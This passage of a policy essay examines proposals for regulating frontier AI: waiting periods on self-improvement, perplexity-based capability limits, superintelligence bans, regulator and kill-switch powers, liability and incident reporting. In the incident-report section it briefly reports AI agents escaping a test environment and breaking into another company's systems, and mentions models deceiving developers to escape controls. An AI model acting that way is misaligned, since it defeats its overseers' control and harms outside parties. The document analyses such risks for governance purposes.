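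A company that sets its own thresholds can also drop them. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Karnofsky is right that early rules need revision, but dropping the tests for a whole category of risk is different from improving them. This category also matters to obsolescence because voting protects people less if AI can reliably sway voters.

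The tests that Amodei wants the law to require cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. A model could pass all of them and still replace the country's accountants. A legislature could also set a threshold for replacing human work, such as the share of paid tasks that a model performs as well as a person at lower cost. A social safeguard, perhaps a tax that does not depend on wages, would have to be in place before a model crossed it. Measuring the share would be harder than testing for dangerous knowledge, because a model's usefulness depends on how firms organise work around it. But even a rough measure would connect the limits on AI to the reforms they are meant to allow time for.

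### Waiting periods

Amodei's most specific proposal is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though he accepts that AI will help with research. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, and an agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. Mynavi News explains that the wait gives human researchers time to study the new model before it influences the next one.

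The effect depends on how quickly a developer would otherwise produce each generation. The table adds the full wait to each cycle, with 75 days as the middle of Amodei's range.

| Time to build the next generation | Generations a year with no wait | With 14 days | With 75 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 months | 6 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| 2 weeks | 26 | 13 | 4.1 |

A 75-day wait would thus hardly delay a slow developer but would greatly delay a very fast one. It would allow no more than five generations a year, however quickly AI learned to build its successors. The 14-day version would allow up to 26, so it would do little to restrain the runaway process that worries Amodei.

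These figures assume that research stops during the wait, which it wouldn't, because the developer still has its staff and its previous model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *w* days delays the next generation by

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

days. A new model that speeds up research by a fifth turns a 75-day wait into a delay of 12.5 days. One that doubles the speed turns it into 37.5 days, and a tenfold gain makes it 67.5. This is a good property in a brake. It costs almost nothing while AI contributes little to AI research, and it tightens as AI takes over.

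Such limits look fairly easy to evade, though. A developer could advance in small steps, none of which counted as "much more capable", or make fewer models with a larger leap between them. The exemption for safety work is hard to police, because learning why a model makes mistakes often shows how to improve it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that in Anthropic's trial the company decides which research counts as safety work. A legal version would at least let someone else make that decision.

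In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk from misaligned AI very small would take many years of slowdown. His objection is at least as strong for social adaptation. The rule also applies only to AI research, so a company that could not yet use its new model to design the next one could still sell it to an employer who wanted to replace bookkeepers.

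### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

OpenAI made a more unusual proposal in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should agree on limits to their models' progress, based partly on a measure called perplexity. Developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

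Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. At each token, the tester notes the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next token and calculates −ln *p*. An untrained model might give "blue" a probability of 0.001% after "The sky is", which scores 11.5. A model that gave it 50% would score 0.69. The average score over all tokens is the log-perplexity, and raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity. If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its log-perplexity is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, which is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If it gave each correct token a probability of 1/2, its perplexity would be 2.

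Pachocki published OpenAI's results on a sample of the company's own code. The third column below converts them into the average probability (geometric mean) the model gave to the correct token, assuming he used natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
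| A more recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Next expected range | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Not yet known |

Perplexity has an advantage over compute as the basis for a limit. Better methods let a developer reach a given perplexity with fewer operations, but they don't change the perplexity at which the developer has to stop. Developers can also track perplexity during training, so they could stop a run when it reaches the limit.

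Perplexity is much less reliable as a measure of intelligence. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity, so a perplexity limit would miss the same later training as a cap on the main training run. He also concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. thezvi adds that perplexity and mathematical ability may have improved together only because everything about the models was improving.

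The score also has an unknown floor, since no model can predict text perfectly. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes about 15% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.3, but about 44% if it is 0.6. A regulator who lowered the limit by equal amounts could therefore allow larger and larger advances without knowing it.

Log-perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare, partly because each laboratory splits text into tokens differently. For example, two models might predict a sentence equally well, each with values of −ln *p* that add up to 4. If one splits the sentence into four tokens and the other into five, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8. On OpenAI's scale, that gap is most of the difference between GPT-3.5 and the company's 2026 models. A developer could stay within a limit by switching to longer tokens, which would raise its score without making its model worse.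 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested dividing by bytes of text instead, which removes this difference.

Differences in training data are a harder problem, because a model that learned mostly from code will predict code better than an equally capable model that learned mostly from books. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for one of its models only because it used the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to test on OpenAI's private sample. Rivals would need a common sample that represented general ability and that none of them had trained on. Pachocki named no first limit or date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He also did not specify how to measure the monitoring milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry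 AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Eight days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. In a post that NDTV Profit (2026) printed in full, Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to be.

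Altman and Brockman would keep a limit in place even for a safe model because of how its superiority would affect people's position, whereas the other proposals let a developer continue once it has shown that its model is safe. This difference bears directly on obsolescence, which could happen even with perfect alignment. Their reasoning fits a view that Altman and Pachocki had expressed in a note earlier in the year, which TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* reported.

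But a limit on how far AI can surpass people could leave the main cause of obsolescence untouched. An AI system can replace an accountant without being smarter than her if it is about as good at the job and costs less. A limit set anywhere above human ability would allow such systems in unlimited numbers. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, would not help a regulator find the human level, because a person's skill at that task reveals very little about how well she does her job. The limit might preserve people's ability to understand and overrule the systems that work for them. Voters and officials who kept that ability could still decide what happened to everyone whose work AI had taken, provided they also kept the power to enforce the decision.

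## Can a law ban superintelligence and still allow useful AI?

A government could also ban superintelligence and allow other AI. A hospital could keep using software that analyzes its scans, and researchers could keep improving that software. For this to work, the law has to define what it bans clearly enough that a developer can tell in advance whether a planned model would be illegal.

### Which kind to forbid

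In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes banning AI that combines autonomy (the ability to act independently), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Superintelligence is a far stronger version of AGI.

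A system that lacks one of these properties could stay legal. A chess program plays better than any person but does nothing else. A driverless car acts on its own but only drives. A chatbot may answer questions on almost any subject but do nothing until someone types one.

Aguirre singles out the combination because it is what makes people so effective, and it would therefore let digital systems replace them entirely. His proposal is meant to prevent obsolescence as well as catastrophe, and he argues that many of the dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment.

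He would enforce the line partly through hard legal caps on the compute used to train AI and to run it. Security features built into AI chips would help enforce the caps. He considers this feasible because only a handful of companies make such chips. The cap on running AI covers what a cap on training alone would miss, but its stated purpose is to stop AI from operating too quickly. If it limited only the speed of each system, an employer could still replace a whole department by running more systems.

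Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, which means paying for any harm their system causes even if they took every reasonable precaution. More limited and controllable systems would qualify for a safe harbour, an exemption from that rule. Suppose an autonomous system has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. Strict liability would cost its developer an average of $100 million a year, which the developer could avoid by requiring a person to approve the system's actions.

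Whether it would do so depends on how much autonomy is worth. If the system replaces 10,000 workers who each cost $60,000 a year, employers save $600 million. A developer who collects half of that can pay for the expected damage of $100 million and keep $200 million. The developer would not have to cover the lost wages, because courts do not normally make a firm compensate the workers its cheaper product replaces. Liability therefore gives developers a good incentive to prevent accidents but only a weak incentive to avoid replacing people.

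"Tool AI", meaning powerful systems that people can control, would remain legal. Aguirre expects such tools to transform medicine, science and education. He would let developers combine them into larger systems as long as people oversee the result. He also leaves open building more powerful AI later, once humanity as a whole decides to and has the scientific understanding and institutions to do it safely.

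In a 2025 public statement, supporters including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in", according to a draft data-centre bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026). The draft also quotes an earlier call for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4. That pause would have ended after a period of time whether or not the safety problems had been solved, whereas the prohibition could last indefinitely.

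Both conditions are vague. It is unclear whether scientists who work for AI companies would count towards a consensus, and buy-in could mean a poll, a vote in a legislature or a referendum in every country. But the second condition is valuable to anyone worried about obsolescence, because superintelligence could be safe and controllable and still leave most people without leverage. If it also needed public consent, voters could hold out for a share of the income and power while their work still mattered.

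### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), which would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

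The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The illustrative 150-megawatt data centre described earlier would reach that threshold in about three days, and as training methods improve, developers will be able to train stronger models without reaching it. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

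Making the pause depend on the department gives a lot of power to whoever controls its budget and appointments. A government could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or try to end it quickly by filling them with people willing to write weak rules.

The bill covers much more than superintelligence, although Casar says it would not pause all AI and has spoken enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of them. These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions.

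Reason objects that this would outlaw the leading models already in use. When they introduced the bill, even its sponsors said that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". They could reply that the bill covers only AI that automates the whole research process, which people still direct. That reply is less convincing for the words "greatly accelerate", because METR found that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic. The ban on deception is even broader and, read literally, would cover a program that bluffs at poker.

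A developer might be able to keep a model legal by removing its dangerous capabilities under the new department's supervision. This could work for a narrow skill such as designing pathogens. Removing the ability to do AI research would be much harder, because it draws on the same programming and reasoning that make a model useful to a hospital or a bank.

A company that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as forced dissolution, in which the company loses its charter and permanently closes. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, much as they could for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. Unlike someone building a nuclear weapon, an AI developer may learn only after training that a model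 is prohibited, so a cautious company would stay well below the legal limit and give up some harmless models too. The sponsors may want that margin, but it reduces how much useful AI the law would allow in practice.

The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to stop other countries from building it. The domestic pause would take effect whether or not those agreements were reached. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to this.

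### Hard cases

Whether an AI exceeds human performance depends on which people it is compared with. Suppose a model does better than a typical adult at 70 of 100 cognitive tasks but better than the best specialist at only 15. It exceeds human performance at most tasks by the first standard but falls far short by the second. Aguirre raises this problem and uses the most capable people as his standard.

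The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later press release introducing the bill, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered only AI that "exceeds" people across most domains. Senator Josh Hawley's separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. Its definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation, according to a summary by Congress Docket, and its threshold for advanced AI is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

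The table compares how these definitions treat ability and autonomy. It leaves out the separate ban on systems that could overthrow or destroy humanity.

| Definition | Ability it requires | Covers AI that only equals people? | Requires autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's AGI | At or above the best people, across a broad range | Yes, if it equals the best | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September | At or above human level across a broad range | Yes | No |
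| Sanders and Casar, 23 September | Above human level across most domains | No | No |
| Hawley's bill | Superhuman | No | Yes |

A system that is superhuman only in mathematics would be legal under Aguirre's proposal and would not count as superintelligence under any of the other definitions, because mathematics is only one domain. But if it can invent better training algorithms, it might greatly accelerate AI research, which the Sanders–Casar bill treats as a precursor. It might also have taken more than 10²⁵ operations to train, in which case the pause would apply. In practice, the system may not be narrow. The OpenAI model whose mathematical results Pachocki called groundbreaking is a language model that can do many other things.

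A group of narrow systems that together run a company is harder to classify. For example, a company might use 20 systems for tasks such as setting prices, ordering supplies, screening job applicants and drafting contracts, each trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Each is below the 10²⁵ threshold and none outperforms people in most domains, but together they took 10²⁶ operations to train and do the work of the company's entire management. If the law treats them separately, a developer can avoid the ban by splitting a general system into parts, but if it treats them as one system, a company could commit a crime by connecting one more piece of software to those it already uses.

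Aguirre would allow such a combination if people oversaw it, so the quality of their oversight is decisive. A manager who has to approve 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, so the systems would be running the company even though a human formally oversaw them.

A model can also become autonomous when someone gives it tools. On its own, it answers a question and stops. But a short program can prompt it for the next step towards a goal, carry out that step, report the result and prompt it again. With access to email and a bank account, the model can then pursue a project for days. If the legal definition requires autonomy, a user could turn a legal model into a forbidden one in an afternoon. The added tools matter less if the definition is based only on cognitive performance, though they would greatly affect whether the system could "carry out" the destruction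 of humanity rather than only plan it.

Sanders and Casar's earlier phrase about systems that someone can easily modify deals with this case better than the later wording. A regulator could test each model with the tools a competent user might add and judge the combination. This seems the right approach, since the developer knows that users will add such tools. But the most capable general chatbots, which are among the most useful AI products, would then be among the first to cross the line.

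A law could avoid some of these problems by protecting the AI that already exists, since a regulator can list existing models far more easily than it can define superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a worldwide halt to dangerous advances that preserves access to current, safe applications. Under such a halt, people might have to do without new systems that would have been both useful and safe.

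### Would a ban keep people necessary?

A ban on superintelligence would still permit AI that replaces workers, because most jobs use only a small part of what a person can do. A bookkeeper's employer pays her to keep books, so a system that does only that is enough to replace her. The ban would also permit tool AI, which could have a similar effect even with a person in charge. If one employee can supervise AI that does the work of 20, the employer needs only 5% of its former staff for the same output.

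The best reply builds on Aguirre's point about generality. Because people are general, a bookkeeper who loses her job can learn another one, whereas a developer would have to build a new narrow system to do that work. Unusual cases, new products and disputes also keep creating tasks that no existing system covers. People would still be needed for the remaining work, which could become very valuable.

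A hypothetical factory makes 100 units a day in ten steps, with ten workers at each step. AI takes over nine of the steps at almost no cost. If all 100 workers move to the last step, the factory can make 1,000 units a day. Each worker then produces ten times as much, so pay could rise a lot. If AI then learns the last step too, nobody will pay a worker more than the AI costs. The simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues predicts this late collapse in wages. A ban that kept even a modest share of essential tasks out of AI's reach could prevent it.

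This is a good argument that a ban could prevent complete obsolescence, but a ban offers much less protection against large job losses. If the factory can sell only 100 units a day, it keeps ten workers and dismisses 90. Those 90 may find other work, but the jobs they could most easily move into may be disappearing too.

The argument also holds only if the ban starts below the point where AI can do everything, and the Sanders–Casar definition may not set the threshold that low. A system that matched people in every domain and exceeded them in few would not be superintelligence under the September 23 wording, although it could do the last step in the factory as well as any worker. It would have counted under the earlier phrase "match or exceed". The pause and the precursor list might still stop such a system, but the pause is temporary and the list mostly concerns weapons, hacking and loss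 of control. Dropping "match" was probably the most important change to the definition for anyone worried about obsolescence.

The ban on systems that could disempower humanity does not address gradual disempowerment either. It covers systems that can plan and execute a seizure of power, but people could lose power gradually without any such plan.

Even a stricter definition would protect some kinds of leverage better than others. Workers might keep their bargaining power if every industry still had tasks that only people could do. But a ruler could suppress a protest with narrow systems such as surveillance software and armed drones. These could remove a government's dependence on human police while most people still had jobs. To preserve that dependence, a ban on superintelligence would need separate rules for policing and the military.

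### Prospects and public opinion

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. In September the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors for acting but declined to endorse the ban, calling instead for "a more measured approach".

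Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that the sponsors wanted the bill to be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers in November. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and they would have to reintroduce it. President Trump can veto a ban whichever party controls Congress, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". A full ban therefore looks very unlikely before he leaves office in 2029.

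Since the elections, Casar has promoted a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might attract Republican votes. As Reason points out, the original bill uses that term only once and never defines it, so the new bill would need its own definition. The skinny bill would also do less about obsolescence than the full ban because, like Amodei's waiting period, it would not stop companies from selling employers the models they already have.

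Aguirre claims that overwhelming majorities want slower AI development and do not want smarter-than-human AI that replaces them at work, fills their culture with machine-made content, concentrates power and threatens their species. Someone could object to any one of these things without supporting a ban. A poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute is more specific, but it concerns AI's environmental impacts. It found that 53% of Americans were "extremely" or "very" concerned about them, up from 41% a year earlier, the Los Angeles Times reported. This concern helps explain why Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both oppose data centres, an alliance that Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes. But voters who worry about water and electricity might be satisfied with cleaner data centres.

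A useful poll on a ban would have to specify what the law would forbid and for how long. People who agree that nobody should build superintelligence until scientists consider it safe might still oppose a permanent ban with 20-year prison sentences. They might also accept a ban on AI that could destroy humanity but reject one on AI that is better than people at most tasks. The word "superintelligence" is also ambiguous in the United States, because Trump has ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Some people could think a superintelligence ban would cover the chatbot on their phone.

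## What can a national regulator require of AI developers?

Even if superintelligence stays legal, a government can regulate the companies that build advanced AI. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei suggests an agency modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. It would test and audit frontier models and could block or reverse the release of an unsafe one, a power no American agency has over AI.

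### Laws in force and proposals

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois passed a related law, SB 315, in early 2026. These laws mainly require transparency and don't let officials keep a dangerous model off the market. In a summary published with Amodei's June essay, Anthropic supports such laws but calls transparency alone "no longer sufficient".

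President Trump's Executive Order 14409 relies on companies to cooperate. In early August the White House finalised tests of whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks, but companies take part voluntarily, according to Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks*. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants the tests to be mandatory and to cover more risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

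The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

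In July, members of both parties introduced two bills in the US House of Representatives. The Frontier Act would create a federal system of audits and emergency orders. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend or shut it down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Neither has become law, and both will lapse in January unless Congress acts. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects Democrats to have a better chance of passing AI legislation once they control both chambers, though Trump may resist.

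| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish safety practices, report incidents | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Passed, takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed | Transparency about safety | None |
| EU AI Act | In force, enforceable for these models since August | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
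| Executive Order 14409 | In effect | Voluntary cyber tests | None |
| Frontier Act | Proposed | Audits, licensed verifiers, incident reports | Temporary emergency orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Keep a means of shutdown | Developer must be able to shut it down |
| Anthropic's June framework | Proposed by a company | Risk reports, independent evaluation | Options for blocking release |
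| Amodei's November principles | Proposed by its chief executive | The same, plus embedded evaluators and limits on pace | Could also block training and internal use |

### Risk assessment before training

Amodei would require a risk assessment when a company starts training a new frontier model and another when it starts using the model internally, according to Mynavi News. When training starts, there is no finished model to test, so the developer has to predict the model's abilities from earlier ones. It also has to show that it could protect the new model from theft. An assessor might find that the company's security is too weak and have it fixed before there is anything to steal, but would miss any ability that nobody expects.

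Anthropic's June framework (2026) would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months. The report would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. For each, the developer would describe what its models can do, how someone could come to harm, which safeguards it uses and how much risk remains. thezvi doubts that a law could specify such a report well enough to stop a determined company from gaming it. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's law and keeps its own separate policy.

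A regulator also needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $100 billion, would pass if its expected benefits were $150 billion but fail if they were $50 billion. The bill does not define benefits, so an assessor might count the money employers save by replacing staff, but the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the workers' lost wages. A model could therefore pass partly because it is good at replacing people.

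### Outside testers and embedded evaluators

Under the Frontier Act, the largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this organisation could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

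An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This is a good incentive because assessors protect their own business by reporting bad news. But developers still choose their assessors, so if one in five is lenient, every developer can hire that one. Anthropic's June framework suggests that an agency could rate assessors and assign the best ones to developers at random, with a common industry fund to pay them.

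Supporters of private verification argue that it uses the industry's specialists and competition between them (for example, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) replies that with only about five frontier companies, government testers could work faster than a private system built from scratch. It also criticises a proposal for a federal centre that would test models before release but could not block them. Under that proposal, developers could release a model if the centre missed a deadline. If the centre could test four models in a quarter and companies submitted ten, six could be released without a finished test.

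Outside testers are good at finding specific dangerous skills in an AI model, such as breaking into a computer network, but less good at showing that a model lacks them. They may also miss problems in how the company works. An embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with employee-like access to the company, could learn that managers had left a worrying result out of a report or overruled a safety team.

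Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily accepted embedded evaluators, but thezvi says they have not given them full employee-like access because they want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who can't attend the relevant meeting or read the relevant code may miss the problems she is there to find. Even with full access, she needs the right to report them to someone who can act. Anthropic's framework would let outside evaluators publish their concerns as long as they did not reveal confidential information. That rule is sensible, but a company could try to classify an embarrassing finding as confidential.

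### Power to stop a model

Anthropic's June framework offers several ways to block or deter deployment. In one, an agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The agency could do this if the developer had skipped a required report, hired an unsuitable evaluator or given the evaluator too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Amodei's November principles would extend the power to training and internal use. Internal use matters because an AI company could get most of the benefit of a dangerous model by using it for its own research without selling it.

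The Frontier Act also covers training and internal use but allows only temporary orders. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days and a final one for up to 90, renewable only on a new finding that the risk was imminent. The developer could challenge the order at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it. These limits protect companies from arbitrary orders, but they make the power unsuitable for a risk that builds slowly, such as gradual disempowerment, which would be hard to call imminent on any particular day.

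A company that disobeyed an order would face a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. That is about 7% of a day's revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year, so for a single violation, criminal prosecution for wilful disobedience would probably be the stronger deterrent.

Shutting down a model after release requires technical means as well as legal power. A developer can stop the copies that run in its own data centres but not those that other people have downloaded or stolen. A shutdown also becomes harder to order as institutions come to rely on the model. If hospitals and tax offices had dismissed the staff who did the work, turning the model off could do more immediate harm than leaving it on.

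### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal dangers that tests missed. Anthropic's framework would give a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a model deceiving the company to escape its controls. The reports can only cover incidents that the developer notices and that fit the legal definition. The framework counts loss of control as an incident in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which might not have qualified as loss of control if nobody was hurt. The Frontier Act's definition doesn't require an injury, which seems better because the point is to learn from accidents before someone dies.

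Europe's experience shows that such definitions matter. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages. The company has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may partly explain the failure to report.

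### Liability for harm

Under liability law, a court decides who must pay for harm after it has happened. Suppose a logistics company uses a developer's AI agent to arrange deliveries, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers and causes $50 million of damage. The court finds the developer 70% at fault because it skipped a standard test for this behaviour, so the developer pays $35 million. The logistics company pays the remaining $15 million because it gave the agent unrestricted access.

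If an incident like this has a 10% chance of happening each year, skipping the test costs the developer an average of $3.5 million a year. A $1 million test that satisfies the developer's duty of care is therefore worth running. Without liability, the supplier would bear the loss and the developer would have less financial reason to test. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), a developer in California can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

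In this example the developer pays because it was careless, whereas under Aguirre's strict liability it would pay even if it had been careful. Amodei would keep the existing rules on carelessness and would not exempt a company just because it complied with an AI law. He is right, because a company that gained immunity by passing the required tests would have no financial reason to investigate a danger the tests left out.

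But liability can't deter a company from risking more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear at least nine tenths of the loss. According to a lawsuit against Anthropic, described by Athrappully, the company told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A regulator that can act before the harm occurs is therefore still necessary.

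### Lawsuits to halt development

That lawsuit is an attempt to use the courts in the same preventive way. Four nonprofits filed it in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want an immediate order forbidding each company to develop or deploy any system more capable than its current best. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that one of the four is the Alliance for Secure AI, the group that had declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban two months earlier.

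An order like this would effectively pause frontier development at the five companies, and a judge would need a way to decide what counts as more capable. Like Casar's skinny bill, it would leave today's models on sale.

Other cases are narrower. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In October, eight states sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. They also want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

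### Regulatory capture

Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control over its own regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, accuses Anthropic of attempting this. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that rules for companies that can afford large legal teams will let those companies write the rules and keep others out. Trump asked in September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. A suspicious explanation is that these leaders expect the regulation to bankrupt other companies instead.

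Sceptics see AI companies' warnings as business strategy, and Anthropic's timing has added to the suspicion. Scientific American reports that the company made an earlier call for a pause days after filing confidentially to go public.

The Frontier Act's strictest rules would apply only to very large companies. A developer would need an annual audit only after spending at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and a licensed verifier only after spending $10 billion. Both requirements also have minimum revenue thresholds. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that this lets smaller companies build technology instead of dealing with red tape. If verification cost $30 million a year, it would add about 1% to the AI spending of a company that had just reached the $10 billion threshold. The price of chips is a much larger barrier to start-ups.

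The industry has also objected to stricter audits, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes in its coverage of the June draft that preceded the Frontier Act. If some of the industry opposes audits, they seem less likely to favor the leading companies.

Anthropic's June framework suggests restraining the officials who would hold this power by making the agency go to court, limiting it to specified violations and requiring it to treat all developers alike. Le Pogam also complains that Amodei says nothing about such restraints, which is unfair to the framework. The more serious danger may be that developers capture the choice of which risks to regulate. A company that sells AI to employers has much more to gain from rules on bioweapons that make its product more trusted than from rules on replacing workers.

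### Federal and state law

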